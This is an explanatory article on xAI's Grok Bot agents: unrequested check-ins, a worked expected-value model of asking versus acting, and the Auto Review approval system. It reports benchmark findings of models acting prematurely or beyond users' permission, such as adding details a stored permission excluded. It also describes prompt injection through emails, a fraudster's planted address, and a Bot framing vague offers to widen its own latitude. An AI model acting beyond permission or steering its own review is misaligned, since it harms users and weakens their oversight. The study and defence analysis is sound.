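The company also hasn't disclosed how often check-ins happen, whether they keep to working hours, or how important or certain something must be before the Bot brings it up. It isn't clear whether check-ins count towards the hourly limits on routines or stop when a user has been away a long time. They probably use some of the weekly allowance, since every Bot reply does. The app can break usage down by Bot or by source, but SpaceXSI doesn't list the sources, so it's unclear whether customers can see how much check-ins use.

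### Turning check-ins off

xAI documents no switch for check-ins and no way to set their frequency. Neither the settings page from SpaceXSI nor Cursor's version of it lists one, and SpaceXSI's *Frequently asked questions*, updated on 12 November, doesn't raise the matter. xAI does warn that some settings depend on the account, and a later version could have added one.

A few related controls probably don't stop the check-ins. Turning off a Bot's notifications silences alerts on the user's devices, but the check-in can still appear in the chat. Hiding the Bot leaves it active. The primary Bot's menu has an option to replace it with another Bot, which presumably takes over the check-ins.

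The app invites users without a primary Bot to create one. Anyone who has never done so should get no check-ins from a primary Bot. For everyone else, deleting the primary Bot might stop the check-ins, but SpaceXSI doesn't explain what happens to the role afterwards, and deletion also erases the Bot's conversations, memory and routines.

The user's remaining option is to tell the primary Bot to check in only on Monday mornings, or never, and to remember the rule. xAI recommends the same method for Bots that message each other too much. The Bot may well comply, but this depends on the same judgment that produces the check-ins, and nobody outside the company has measured how reliably Bots follow such instructions.

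## When an unrequested offer is worth making

A primary Bot that notices an unfinished budget can leave it alone, ask whether the user wants it finished, or finish it. If it says nothing, the user may miss help they would have liked. Asking interrupts the user, and if the Bot finishes the budget without asking, the work may have to be undone.

The usual way of comparing these choices is by expected value, an approach that dates from Eric Horvitz's 1999 paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*. ("Mixed-initiative" means that either the person or the software can take the next step.) Horvitz, then at Microsoft Research, illustrated the idea with LookOut, an assistant for the Outlook email program. LookOut read each message the user opened and estimated how likely the user was to want an appointment made from it. Depending on the estimate, it did nothing, asked the user, or opened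 the calendar and filled in the details.

### Silence, asking and acting

The expected value of a choice is the average result it would have if the same situation came up many times. You calculate it by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results.

In Horvitz's notation, G is a goal the user may have, such as getting the budget finished, and E is the evidence the software has. The probability that the user has the goal, given that evidence, is p(G|E), or p for short. A is acting, and D, for dialogue, is asking the user first. ¬ means "not", so ¬A is doing nothing and ¬G means that the user doesn't have the goal. Utility, written u, is the value of an outcome to the user, so u(A,G) is the value of acting when the user has the goal.

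Horvitz measured utility on a scale from zero to one, but minutes are easier to picture. In this invented example, a wanted task saves the user 10 minutes, an unwanted one takes 40 minutes to undo, and an offer takes 1 minute to read. Doing nothing counts as zero.

| Choice | The user wants the task | The user doesn't want it |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | u(¬A,G) = 0 | u(¬A,¬G) = 0 |
| Ask | u(D,G) = 10 − 1 = 9 | u(D,¬G) = −1 |
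| Act | u(A,G) = 10 | u(A,¬G) = −40 |

The expected values, in minutes, are then:

- Acting: 10p − 40(1 − p) = 50p − 40
- Asking: 9p − 1(1 − p) = 10p − 1

Asking is better than staying silent when p, the probability that the user wants the task, is above 0.1. Acting without asking is better than staying silent only when p is above 0.8, and better than asking only when p is above 0.975. The last threshold is high because asking takes one minute and prevents a 40-minute loss whenever the user doesn't want the task. Skipping the question saves time on average only if the chance of being wrong is below one in 40.

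If there is a 50% chance that the user wants the budget finished, asking first gains 4 minutes on average, while finishing it without asking loses 15. Even if the chance is 90%, asking gains 8 minutes and finishing it without asking gains only 5.

These thresholds depend on the user's situation. Horvitz pointed out that an unwanted action does more damage when the user is concentrating on something else, so the software should be surer before it acts. A user in a hurry loses more when the software does nothing, which lowers the threshold. LookOut's users could enter their own utilities or directly set the two thresholds, one for asking and one for acting. Grok Bot's users have no comparable setting for check-ins.

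When a Bot drafts the work before it asks, as in several of xAI's examples, its question takes more of the user's time to answer. If the user needs three minutes to read the draft, asking yields 10p − 3 and is worthwhile only when p is above 0.3. The draft may still be a good idea, because the user can see exactly what they are agreeing to.

### An offer to eight colleagues

In a shared channel, an offer takes time from everyone who reads it. If eight colleagues spend a minute each, asking yields 10p − 8, so it beats silence only when p is above 0.8. Acting also breaks even at 0.8. Silence is best below that point and acting is best above it, so asking is never the best choice.

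With these numbers, asking stops being the single best option at any value of p once there are eight readers. With seven, it is still best when p is between 0.7 and 0.825. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general version of this result. If the value of each option is a straight line plotted against p, the agent should pick the option whose line is highest at the current p, and an option whose line is never highest can be ignored. With eight readers, the line for asking reaches the top at only one value of p, where it ties with another option.

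A Team Bot shouldn't treat this as a reason to act without asking. It could ask just one colleague, which would again take only a minute. The calculation also applies only if the Bot doesn't tell the team what it has done. If it posts a notice and eight people each spend a minute reading it, acting yields 50p − 48. Asking is then better than acting at any p below 1, provided that the Bot doesn't need to post a notice about a job the team had agreed to.

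### Mistaken answers, waiting and lasting harm

The example assumes that the user answers correctly and immediately, and that the Bot does the task properly and has a good estimate of p. It also assumes that 40 minutes of work fixes any mistake, and that one interruption doesn't make the user less willing to read later offers.

Suppose the person wrongly approves one unwanted task in ten. The expected value of asking is then 10p − 1 − 4(1 − p), or 14p − 5, so asking is better than staying silent only when p is above about 0.36, instead of 0.1. The threshold between asking and acting falls only from 0.975 to 0.972. Mistaken approvals reduce the value of speculative offers most, because most of those tasks are unwanted, which gives the person more chances to approve one by mistake.

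Silence can also be worth more than zero, since the agent can reconsider later. Tang and colleagues include this in their model as the option value of waiting. If p is 0.5, asking now is worth 4 minutes. But suppose that by tomorrow the Bot will know without asking whether the user wants the budget finished. Waiting is then worth 5 minutes, because the Bot has a 50% chance of saving the user 10 minutes and no risk of bothering them with an unwanted offer. If the delay reduces the saving to 6 minutes, waiting is worth only 3 and the Bot should ask today.

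The result changes most when nobody can undo the harm. If a loss of L minutes replaces the 40 minutes, acting beats asking only when p is above 1 − 1/L. For a mistake that costs the equivalent of two 40-hour weeks, or 4,800 minutes, p has to exceed about 0.9998. A guess based on somebody's email and calendar is unlikely to be that reliable.

Asking also becomes riskier. With the same one-in-ten rate of mistaken approvals, asking about such a task yields 490p − 481, so it is better than saying nothing only when p is above 0.98. Requiring the Bot to always ask first protects well against mistakes that are easy to fix, but much less against permanent ones. For a permanent action, the Bot might do better to prepare the work and leave the last step to the person.

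Some harms, such as sending one customer's confidential file to another, are hard to express in minutes. Tang and colleagues therefore apply two tests before the agent compares any values. The agent must have verified permission for the action, and a belief that the user would probably agree doesn't count. The chance of a severe loss must also stay below a fixed limit. If an action fails either test, no expected time saving can justify it, although the agent may still be allowed to ask for permission.

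### How often agents misjudge what people want

Early results were poor. *HALO* (Pei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces the recent work to "Proactive Agent" (2024) by Lu and colleagues, who trained agents to propose tasks after observing what a user was doing. For their benchmark, ProactiveBench, they used a second model, trained on people's decisions to accept or reject help, to judge the proposals. The agent's F1 score, which combines the share of its offers that people wanted with the share of wanted help that it offered, was 66.47%.

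*PRISM* (2026) reports a false-alarm rate of 50.22% for a model with that same score. If a false alarm means an offer that nobody wanted, the two figures imply that the model caught nearly every case where help was welcome, but made about as many unwanted offers as wanted ones. PRISM's own agent weighs the harm of a false alarm against the harm of missing a need, and uses slower reasoning only for borderline cases. It cut the false-alarm rate to 22.94% and raised F1 to 86.61%. These figures were scored automatically, but human experts who checked the system found a similar false-alarm rate of 25.91%.

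In the worked example, p would be about 0.5 for the older agent's offers and about 0.77 for the newer one's. At 0.77, asking one person saves nearly 7 minutes on average, while acting without asking still loses more than a minute. Offering to eight colleagues would also lose a little time. The newer agent's judgment was much better, but not by enough to make acting first the better general policy. An agent that could recognise its surest cases might reasonably act on those without asking.

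*HALO* is the more useful test of current models. Pei and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to write 400 scenarios set in simulated email, calendar, chat, contacts and payment apps, and had people audit them. Ten models then had to find the relevant evidence and decide whether to act. Twenty trained annotators judged 8,000 responses, giving each a single verdict on whether the help was useful, well founded, and suitable in timing and scope. They could also approve a decision to do nothing.

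The best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave an acceptable response 72.88% of the time. xAI's Grok 4.7 came third with 65.25%. Annotators judged 21.38% of Grok's responses premature and 14.63% excessive, meaning the model went beyond what the evidence or the user's permission supported. Across all ten models, 61.2% of the rejected responses had at least one of these faults.

Grok 4.7 is the closest model in these experiments to xAI's product, but its results may not apply to Grok Bot, which adds its own instructions, memory and approval rules. Any of these could make the Bot more or less restrained. The scenarios were also designed to contain needs, so the results don't predict how often a real user would get a bad offer.

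Restraint was one of the main differences between models. Gemini 3.8 Flash chose to do nothing in 30.13% of its responses, Grok 4.7 in only 3.63%. Pei and colleagues also compared Flash with the older Gemini 3.1 Pro at 623 identical points in the scenarios. Pro intervened about 29 percentage points more often, and its acceptability was nearly 15 points lower. It did provide more acceptable help, but it lost far more by intervening when it should have stayed quiet. (More intervention is not always worse: a similar comparison of two Qwen models went the other way.)

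Even a well-timed action can go too far. In one family scenario, the user's stored permission allowed a message containing only the words "kitchen sneakers". Qwen 3.8 27B sent only that, and the annotator accepted the response. Claude Opus 5.5 had read the same restriction but added a name, a location and a request about Saturday morning, which the annotator judged excessive. An office assistant could make the same mistake by adding helpful detail to an email the user meant to keep vague.

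The experiment provides much less evidence about drafting, because only 4.18% of the responses prepared something without committing the user to it. In xAI's own examples, Bots often return with a draft. About 69% of the responses were reminders or other ways of drawing the user's attention to something.

Annotators accepted 59.0% of those reminders when the model had opened relevant records or files, and 40.8% when it hadn't. The gap shrinks to about 9 percentage points after adjusting for the model and the situation, and it may not be causal. Still, it makes the privacy problem with unrequested work harder to avoid. A Bot will probably make worse offers if it reads little before the user agrees, but reading a lot by then means it has already used information the user might have withheld.

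More reasoning doesn't always help either. *ProAgentBench* (2026), which uses data from people's real computer activity, describes a case where someone had several browser tabs open, one of them about Google Gemini. Without step-by-step reasoning, the model correctly concluded that the person needed no help. When it reasoned step by step, it inferred that the person might be doing research and that a researcher might need assistance, so it wrongly concluded that the person needed help. One example can't show how common this is, but a primary Bot looking through a user's unfinished work could reason its way to an unwanted offer in a similar way.

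### Timing and the cost of interruption

People can want help but not want it yet. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When Should AI Chime In?*, tested the timing of help separately from its quality. They had 89 people hold 35 typed group conversations about research topics or plans for a trip or event. Afterwards, the participants wrote factual messages that an AI could usefully have contributed and marked when each would have been welcome. Fifteen AI models then followed the conversations turn by turn and decided when to post the messages.

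The models posted too early for every participant 46.4% of the time and chose a moment that was ideal for at least one participant only 19.0% of the time. When they could see the whole conversation first, they found an ideal moment in 57.8% of cases. So the models could recognise a good moment in hindsight but were bad at waiting for one. In 92.8% of their explanations for posting, they argued only that the message was relevant, and they explicitly considered waiting in just 0.14%.

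People found it difficult too. Outsiders who made the same live decisions were too early 39.7% of the time. The participants all agreed on the ideal moment for only 30% of the messages, though 77% had at least one moment that everyone could accept. For a Team Bot in a busy channel, this means a good moment often exists but is easy to miss. Timing may matter less in Slack than in these conversations, which lasted 15 to 25 minutes, because colleagues can leave a message until later.

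Participants said that the message shouldn't appear at all in only 44 of the 1,091 judgments. The information was nearly always welcome at some point, but the models got the timing wrong about half the time. So the p in Horvitz's model has to be the probability that the user wants the help now.

The best field evidence comes from programmers. *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (Kuo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a five-day study of 15 professional developers who did their normal work in a JetBrains code editor that made unprompted suggestions. The study recorded whether they opened, dismissed or ignored each of 229 offers. They opened 52% of the offers that appeared just after they had committed a finished set of changes, but only 31% of those that appeared because they had just declined an AI edit. They dismissed 62% of the offers in this second group, which one developer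 said felt "like advertisement".

Counting the offers that developers opened overstates how many they wanted. Two thirds of the developers said the suggestions helped them finish tasks faster, but only 27% rated the suggestions in the chat as reliable. The number of active computers also fell from 18 on the first day to 8 on the fifth, so the later results may come from the people who liked the feature most.

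Kuo and colleagues also timed how long developers took to respond to a suggested piece of code. The average was 45.4 seconds when the AI had started the conversation and 101.4 seconds when the developer had. The first figure is close to the one minute in the worked example, but it covers only suggestions that developers accepted or copied. It leaves out the offers they dismissed and the time they needed to get back into their work, so it doesn't measure how much time an interruption takes. An unwanted offer could take a second to close or disrupt a developer's concentration for several minutes.

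Repeated interruptions can also make people dislike help they would otherwise value. In *Oops, Not Now* (2026), a study of an AI helper for a game, four of the ten players complained about unprompted advice. One said the advice came after every update, even when the update was unfinished. The players rarely objected to the advice itself, and several liked the same kind of explanation when they asked for it.

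How the agent asks also matters. Twenty people who tried the assistant in *ProAgent* (2025) preferred concrete information, such as arrival times and price comparisons, to a general question about whether they needed help. Many saw the general question as a needless interruption. It takes the user's time without telling them anything, whereas "The budget has no travel costs yet, shall I add last year's?" is useful even if the answer is no, because it points out the gap. Ninety percent of the participants had never used a proactive assistant before, so their preferences might change with experience.

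Unprompted messages can improve results in the right setting. *Must AI Spell It Out?* (2026) tested 114 participants who dealt with problems in a time-critical task. When an assistant planned which alerts to give, they responded correctly to 85.8% of the critical problems, compared with 78.5% in the baseline condition. They also got better at telling real problems from spurious ones, so the gain didn't come from reacting to everything. The researchers knew which problems were real, which is rarely possible in an office, where nobody knows for certain whether a customer like Acme needs a check-in on Thursday.

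### What xAI has published

Nobody can place Grok Bot in this model with any confidence, because xAI hasn't published the necessary figures. TMTPost found that the release of version 1.0 lacked success rates and speed and resource comparisons. xAI also hasn't published how often users accept a primary Bot's offers.

An acceptance rate would be a good start, but it would not count the times a Bot should have offered help and didn't. Tang and colleagues explain that a bad offer produces a rejection, but silence produces no evidence of whether the user needed help. A Bot could therefore have a very high acceptance rate by offering to do only the most obvious tasks. To measure missed opportunities, xAI would have to ask users about times when the Bot had said nothing.

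The evidence xAI offers is mostly testimonial. In its August launch post, a salesperson called Bennett reported feeling "2-3x more efficient" because the Bot works "without me verifying and reviewing". This is an impression of time saved, and the unchecked work may contain mistakes that Bennett hasn't found yet. In the same post, Emma from operations said she checked on her Bots every 15 minutes at first and later left them to work. Her growing trust doesn't establish how often they were right.

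In September, xAI described an internal purchasing agent called Haggle Bot. According to TMTPost, it examined supplier contracts, software subscriptions and usage data and identified more than $100,000 in possible direct savings. The company had assigned it that job, so the example isn't evidence about unrequested work. It does show where an agent could usefully look for work, since a person can quickly check a list of unused subscriptions and a single good find may be worth thousands of dollars.

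### What initiative costs the customer

The worked example counts only the user's time, not what the Bot uses when it stays silent. Grok Bot probably uses some of the weekly allowance even then, because the model has to run before it can decide that nothing is worth raising. The *HALO* data suggest that deciding this can take as much work as helping. Gemini 3.8 Flash used an average of 16.74 commands when it rightly did nothing, compared with 14.65 when it gave acceptable help. The two groups of cases were different, so this isn't a precise comparison, but a Bot that often checks for something to raise and rarely speaks could still use a noticeable part of the allowance.

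Anecdotes from users give only a rough idea of the possible bills. Copes noticed that quite a few people replying to xAI's August access announcement were reaching their limits sooner than they expected. People with a complaint are more likely to reply, and xAI has since changed its plans. Customers on the current plans can set a monthly limit on extra spending, which seems sensible for anyone who lets a Bot look for its own work.

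In the most striking case, which is probably unusual, the owner of 21 Bots spent $325 beyond his subscription in a month. According to TMTPost, he was fairly happy with the quality of the work. He couldn't break the bill down by Bot, so it is unclear how much of the money, if any, went on tasks nobody had requested. He asked other Reddit users whether he should replace the 21 Bots with two or three, each responsible for a whole workflow.

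## What a Bot may do before a person approves

A Bot may take many small steps to finish one task, and few people would use it if they had to approve every step. xAI leaves most of the checking to a second AI model, in a feature called Auto Review. According to SpaceXSI's *Approvals, security, and privacy* (last updated 23 November), a Bot takes most actions without asking the user.

### How Auto Review works

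Before a Bot runs a command, uses a connected app or clicks something on its cloud computer, Auto Review checks the action. It can allow the action, block it, or have the Bot post an approval card in the chat. The card shows the operation and its inputs, such as the recipient and text of an email, and the Bot waits for an answer.

SpaceXSI's *Grok Bot security* describes the checker as "an independent review model", so the Bot doesn't approve its own actions. xAI doesn't name the review model. If it is closely related to the model that runs the Bot, both could make the same mistakes.

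Auto Review covers running commands, calling apps, using the computer, changing routines and their triggers, and handing work to certain other agents. If a Bot could create routines unchecked, it could turn its own idea into a standing instruction.

xAI's two accounts of the feature don't quite match. In the user guide, Auto Review checks "each action" and either lets it run or has the Bot ask. In the security guide, it checks "risky" actions and can also refuse one outright. Perhaps the software passes harmless actions quickly and examines the rest. Neither guide explains what the user sees after a refusal.

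Auto Review is on by default. A user can switch it off in the app's general settings unless an administrator forbids this. While it is off, the Bot acts without any prior check and the user's own rules have no effect. xAI also has built-in safety checks that "always apply" regardless of the user's rules, but it isn't clear whether they run when Auto Review is off.

Because the reviewer is an AI model, it can let a harmful action through or interrupt a harmless one. xAI has published no error rates for it, and advises customers to also limit what a Bot can access. The company's own support team initially gave its Bot less freedom than a new customer's Bot has by default. In a September post about customer support, SpaceXSI (2026) said the team began by limiting the Bot to internal notes and requiring human approval for every "write action", which presumably means any change to a ticket or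 another record.

### Answering cards and writing rules

A typical card has three buttons. "Allow once" lets the Bot carry out the action and saves nothing. "Always allow" also lets it act, but saves a rule so that similar actions can run without a card in future. If the user chooses "Deny", the Bot doesn't act, and it won't try or ask again until the user sends another message.

A denial can therefore be short-lived. If a user refuses at ten o'clock to let a Bot email a customer, then asks it about restaurants at eleven, the Bot may ask again to send the email. To give a more lasting answer, the user has to create a custom rule by describing an action in plain words and choosing "Ask first" or "Allow automatically". For work in the cloud, "Ask first" is the strictest rule because there is no "never" option.

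An "Ask first" rule overrides an "Allow automatically" rule when an action matches both. For example, if one rule allows replies to customers and another requires the Bot to ask before sending any email that mentions a price, a reply that quotes a price produces a card. An action that matches an "Allow automatically" rule still runs only if Auto Review finds no other reason to stop it. An "Ask first" rule always stops a matching action, but presumably a model has to judge whether the action matches. xAI recommends short rules about one known action, such as sending external email, and warns against broad ones such as "allow everything in the browser".

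Each user can have 20 rules of each kind. If all 20 "Allow automatically" rules are in use, pressing "Always allow" on a card replaces the oldest one. The user may then get a card for something they approved months ago, which is inconvenient but cautious. SpaceXSI's *Grok Bot for teams and enterprises* advises members to prefer "Allow once" for anything that affects accounts, money or shared resources.

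Some approval cards carry a warning that the action can't be undone, changes security settings or shares data outside the chat. A card without a warning can still authorise a lot of work, since one approval may cover many actions. *Using Grok Bot to detect and respond to incidents* (Bowie and Hopkinson, 2026) describes a case from 18 September in which a support engineer at xAI reviewed and approved a batch, and a Bot cleared 204 customer tickets in about ten minutes. The paper doesn't specify whether the engineer used an approval card.

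### Stricter rules for background work

xAI is more cautious about work that the user didn't start in chat. A card that results from a chat request has no time limit. A card from a routine, an incoming message or other background work expires after 30 minutes, and the Bot doesn't carry out the action. In its FAQ, SpaceXSI includes messages from other Bots in this group, so a request from one Bot to another doesn't count as the user's own. xAI doesn't mention the primary Bot's check-ins, but they are almost certainly background work too.

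A user who goes to lunch will therefore come back to a card marked "Expired" rather than to an action they never approved, but useful work may not get done. In August, the app marked a waiting card as "Needs attention" in the sidebar, and SpaceXSI offered notifications for each Bot that needed input. Someone who has silenced the primary Bot to avoid its check-ins could easily also miss a card.

Cards also close when the user sends a new message in the same chat or changes the Auto Review settings. An expired card may still have an "Always allow next time" button, which saves a rule for future actions with one click. To approve only the action they missed, the user has to send a new message asking the Bot to try again. It seems backwards that lasting permission is easier to give than permission for a single action.

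For email, the rules depend on whose address the Bot uses and how the work began.

| Email | What happens |
|---|---|
| From the Bot's own address, after a request in chat | It goes out once Auto Review allows it or the user approves a card |
| From the Bot's own address, from a routine, an incoming message or other work the user didn't start with that request | It waits as a draft until the user presses Send |
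| A forward from the Bot's own address, or an email with an attachment Auto Review can't fully read | It always waits for the user's approval |
| From the user's Gmail or Outlook account | It waits as a draft, unless the user has turned drafts off for that Bot |

The user can edit a Gmail or Outlook draft, check its recipients and attachments, and then send or discard it. If an attached file has changed since the Bot prepared the draft, Grok Bot sends nothing and reopens the card so the user can review it again.

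If a user turns these drafts off, the Bot can send directly, subject to Auto Review. SpaceXSI mentions no exception for background work in this case. If there is none, a Bot could send an unrequested email from the user's own account, while the same email from the Bot's address would have to wait. Most users would probably want the stricter rule for mail in their own name.

Auto Review takes into account what the user asked for in their own messages, but text from an email or a web page doesn't count as the user's request. If a supplier writes "please forward last year's contracts", that doesn't authorize the Bot to send them. An incoming email can still start a routine, but the Bot's authority then comes from the routine's instructions.

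This rule is a defence against prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material that an AI agent will read. Grok Bot also labels outside material as untrusted when passing it to the model. xAI acknowledges that these defences reduce the risk but don't remove it, which is one reason to keep an approval step before any serious action.

### Memory and saved payment cards

Auto Review doesn't check most changes to settings or what a Bot writes to its memory. SpaceXSI's *Grok Bot security FAQ* gives both as examples of side effects that the review doesn't cover, so there may be others.

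Saving a note sends nothing and spends nothing, but it could influence a Bot's later offers. For example, a Bot might conclude from one accepted offer that the user likes late invoices chased immediately, and save that as a preference. SpaceXSI provides no screen where users can read a personal Bot's memory, so they have to ask the Bot what it remembers, then correct it or tell it to forget.

Payments are another exception. Once a user saves a payment card in Vault, Grok Bot's store for logins, payment cards and contact details, the Bot can use it at checkout without a separate approval each time. According to xAI's guides from 23 November, the Bot can also see the card's number and security code in chats in the Grok Bot app, so that it can type them in. Two older and less specific guides, from 12 November, state that Bots fill in saved cards without seeing the details.

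The app's shopping feature has a confirmation step in which the Bot shows the shop, items, delivery address and total, and the user presses a button to pay. xAI doesn't explain how this fits with its warning about saved cards. Most likely, the button applies only to purchases through that feature, while a saved card also works when a Bot checks out on an ordinary website.

Auto Review may still stop a website purchase, because it covers computer use. An "Ask first" rule for purchases should also produce an approval card. But xAI advises people not to save a payment card if they want to approve every payment. That is safer than a rule because it doesn't depend on a model detecting that the Bot is about to buy something. A user who has already saved a payment card can remove it in the Vault settings.

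### One follow-up from offer to finish

In this example, an account manager named Dana promised a customer, Acme, a revised quote by Tuesday. It is now Thursday, and nobody has sent it. Dana uses the default settings and has connected her Gmail account and the company's customer database.

xAI's accounting department has a Bot for a related job. Bains, Smerdon and Jenks (2026), in *Building an accounting team with Grok Bot*, describe five Team Bots, including a Collections Bot, that work independently and involve people when something needs human judgment or approval. Their managers assigned them those jobs. Dana has assigned nothing, so her primary Bot has only its own judgment that the quote matters.

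| Step | What the Bot does | What Dana can do | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Notice | Reads her mail and finds that no quote went out | Very little, unless a rule makes the Bot ask before reading mail | Mostly inference |
| 2. Offer | Asks in chat whether to write the follow-up | Accept, change, refuse or ignore the offer | xAI describes offers but not what they look like |
| 3. Prepare | Finds the price list, makes the quote and writes the email | Watch, redirect or stop the work | Documented |
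| 4. Send | Shows a Gmail draft with the quote attached | Edit, send or discard it | Documented |
| 5. Record | Marks the quote as sent in the customer database | Answer an approval card, if one appears | Review documented, outcome uncertain |
| 6. Follow up | Creates a routine to look for a reply on Monday | Answer a card, if one appears, or pause the routine later | Review documented, outcome uncertain |
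| 7. Remember | Saves a note that she likes late quotes chased | Ask what it saved and tell it to forget | Documented |

Dana has the most control at step 4, when she can see the recipient, the wording and the attachment before anything reaches Acme. If the Bot has used last year's prices, she can discard the draft and lose only some time and usage.

She has much less control at step 1, because the Bot may have read the correspondence before she knew it was looking. She could write a rule that makes it ask before opening her mail, but a check-in is background work, so the resulting card would probably expire after half an hour. The rule would also produce so many cards that the Bot would hardly be useful for email.

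The offer at step 2 is probably an ordinary chat message rather than an approval card. If so, the 30-minute limit wouldn't apply to it. Dana could accept on Friday afternoon, when a colleague may already have sent the quote. A careful Bot would check again before writing, but xAI documents no rule requiring this.

Step 5 has no draft stage. Auto Review may treat the database entry as routine and allow it, even though colleagues will rely on it. If Dana wants to see such changes before they are made, she needs an "Ask first" rule for them.

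If Acme hasn't replied by Monday, the routine may write a reminder. A reminder from the Bot's own address has to stay a draft until a person approves it, even though Dana accepted the original offer. A reminder from her Gmail account would also need approval, because she has left the default on.

### What counts as the request after a simple "yes"

Suppose Dana answered the offer with just "yes". Auto Review considers what she asked for in her own messages, but this reply contains no recipient, price or limit; those details are in the Bot's offer.

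xAI documents only part of the answer. Its user guide states that Auto Review "takes into account" the user's request. Its security guide puts this more strongly, with actions checked "against the member's request when enforcement is on". Enforcement is the setting that lets an Enterprise administrator lock Auto Review on, so this wording leaves some doubt about whether other customers get the same comparison. Neither guide covers a request that began as the Bot's own proposal, and the rest has to be inference.

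Auto Review most likely reads a person's "yes" together with the Bot's offer. People often answer a Bot's questions with "go ahead" or "the second one" during work they requested themselves, and a reviewer that saw only those words couldn't interpret them.

Because the Bot words the offer, it also sets the standard for reviewing its own work. A yes to "Shall I email Sarah the quote you agreed on Monday?" permits only that email, while a yes to "Shall I sort out Acme?" could cover an email, a discount and a change to the contract. Dana might say yes to both, particularly on her phone between meetings, so a Bot that made vaguer offers could end up with more freedom.

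A Bot's offer could also bring outside text into the user's request. For example, a fraudster posing as Acme might email Dana to ask that future quotes go to a new address. The email has no authority by itself, but if the Bot believes it and asks "Shall I send the quote to Acme's new contact?", Dana's "yes" would seem to approve the fraudster's address. Auto Review might detect where the address came from, and Dana could still catch it in the Gmail draft. Either check could fail, and she will have no draft to check if she has turned that feature off.

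xAI could avoid both problems by hiding the Bot's messages from the reviewer, so that the Bot couldn't argue for its own action. But then "yes" would authorise almost nothing. Auto Review would have to send Dana many more cards or judge the actions by their general risk. It probably considers risk in any case, since the card warnings mention irreversible actions and data leaving the chat. That would help with a wrong address but not much with an ordinary email that goes further than Dana intended.

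This ambiguity affects email sent from the Bot's own address. If Dana's "yes" counts as asking for the email in chat, the Bot can send it as soon as Auto Review allows. If the email counts as work she "didn't start with that request", it waits as a draft. Both interpretations are reasonable, since the Bot started the work but Dana did eventually ask for the email. A user could test this by accepting the Bot's offer to send them a harmless email, though one result wouldn't prove that the Bot always behaves the same way.

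The safest reply is a full instruction, such as "Yes, send Sarah the quote we agreed on Monday, don't offer a discount, and show me the draft first." This puts the limits in Dana's own message, where Auto Review should take them into account however it treats the Bot's offer. It takes perhaps 20 seconds longer to write than "yes". A thumbs-up gives Auto Review even less information than a "yes", and xAI advises users not to rely on a reaction alone for a safety-critical decision.

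When a Bot works before Dana has answered, Auto Review has no "yes" to interpret and must rely on her rules, the apparent risk of each action and perhaps her earlier messages. Reading a thread and writing a private draft will probably pass, so Auto Review is better suited to stopping a harmful last step than to stopping unwanted preparation.

### Stopping a Bot and taking over

A user can stop a Bot by sending it "Stop now". This doesn't undo what the Bot has already done, so an email that has reached Acme stays there. If the Bot has passed part of the task to another Bot, the user should probably stop that one separately.

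SpaceXSI points out that closing the app or the laptop doesn't stop a Bot. Pausing a routine prevents later runs, but a direct message is the better way to stop a task already in progress.

The user can also watch the Bot's computer. An icon turns purple while the computer is active, and selecting it opens a side panel where the user can follow every click. xAI's designers tried keeping the screen permanently beside the conversation, but they made it less visible after finding that the more prominent it was, the more the product "encouraged users to supervise it", in SpaceXAI's words.

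A user can also take over by opening the computer, choosing "Take control", doing what is needed and handing it back. xAI designed this mainly for steps that a Bot can't or shouldn't do alone, such as using a passkey, passing a CAPTCHA or confirming a payment with a bank. It could presumably also help a user who sees the Bot filling in the wrong form. But taking control may not stop work through a connected app, which doesn't need the screen, so "Stop now" is still the safer first move.

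Before a Bot phones a business, the user sees whom it will call and chooses "Call" or "Cancel". During the call, the user can read a live transcript, hang up or, when the option appears, join the conversation.

### Limiting access

A separate setting from Auto Review controls a Bot's access to the user's own Mac or Windows computer. By default, the Bot asks before running each command there, and the card shows the exact command. The alternatives are "Always allow" and "Never allow", and xAI recommends "Never allow" unless a Bot has a specific reason to use local files. If the user chooses "Always allow" or "Never" the first time a Bot asks, the choice applies to all the user's Bots, so choosing "Always allow" for one trusted Bot also allows the others.

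Dana's Bot did all its work in the cloud, so blocking local access wouldn't have changed anything. To keep the Bot out of her mail, she would have to disconnect Gmail, revoke the permission in her Google account and sign out of Gmail in the Bot's browser. Deleting the Bot wouldn't be enough, because its browser is shared and would stay signed in.

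## What an employer can enforce and record

A personal Bot like Dana's takes instructions from one person, but a Team Bot can have dozens of users, and several groups shape what it does. The owner is the member who shares the Bot. The owner and any Managers write its job description and can give it apps, files and secret keys. Members are the colleagues who may use it, either the whole team or only certain people and groups. The company's administrators can also write Team Rules for every Bot, such as xAI's example, "never move company data to personal accounts."

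Members can add their own requests but can't turn off a Team Rule. xAI's guides don't cover what happens when a request conflicts with the Bot's description. If a Bot's description includes chasing late payers and a member tells it to leave Acme alone, the Bot presumably has to judge whether that applies only in the member's own chat.

### Private chats and shared knowledge

SpaceXSI says each member's chat with a Team Bot is private, even from the owner and Managers. In that chat, the Bot uses the member's usage allowance and, after asking, their connected accounts. In Slack channels and group chats, it works on its own separate computer. Files that an owner adds are available in every colleague's chat, so an owner who uploads a salary spreadsheet to help the Bot plan a budget may be sharing it with the whole department.

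Because of this privacy, a member can ask about parental leave without the Bot's owner reading the question. But if the Bot keeps making bad offers in private chats, the owner won't know unless colleagues complain.

What a Team Bot remembers about working with one person stays private to that person and the Bot. Only what it learns for the whole team goes to the owner or a Manager for approval. In an example on SpaceXAI's product page, someone says that the customer Acme "only signs annual". The Bot saves this to memory, then suggests making annual renewals the default for Acme, with buttons for "Update" and "Not now". A Manager may have no more information about Acme's contracts than the Bot, and if the remark is wrong and the Manager approves it for the team, the mistake could affect every colleague who deals with Acme.

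### Who approves a task that the Bot raised

In a Slack thread, only the person who asked for the work can answer the approval card. The card offers "Allow once" and "Deny" but no lasting permission. In a Grok Bot group chat, only the person whose message the Bot is answering can approve, and everyone else sees whose approval is needed. This comes from the guide that SpaceXSI updated on 23 November. SpaceXSI wrote in a 12 November guide that approval requests don't appear in group chats, so the feature has probably changed.

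These rules cover tasks that somebody asked for. xAI doesn't document who can answer the card when a Team Bot raises a task itself. The closest rule is that a Team Bot in a Slack channel acts for the teammate who mentioned it.

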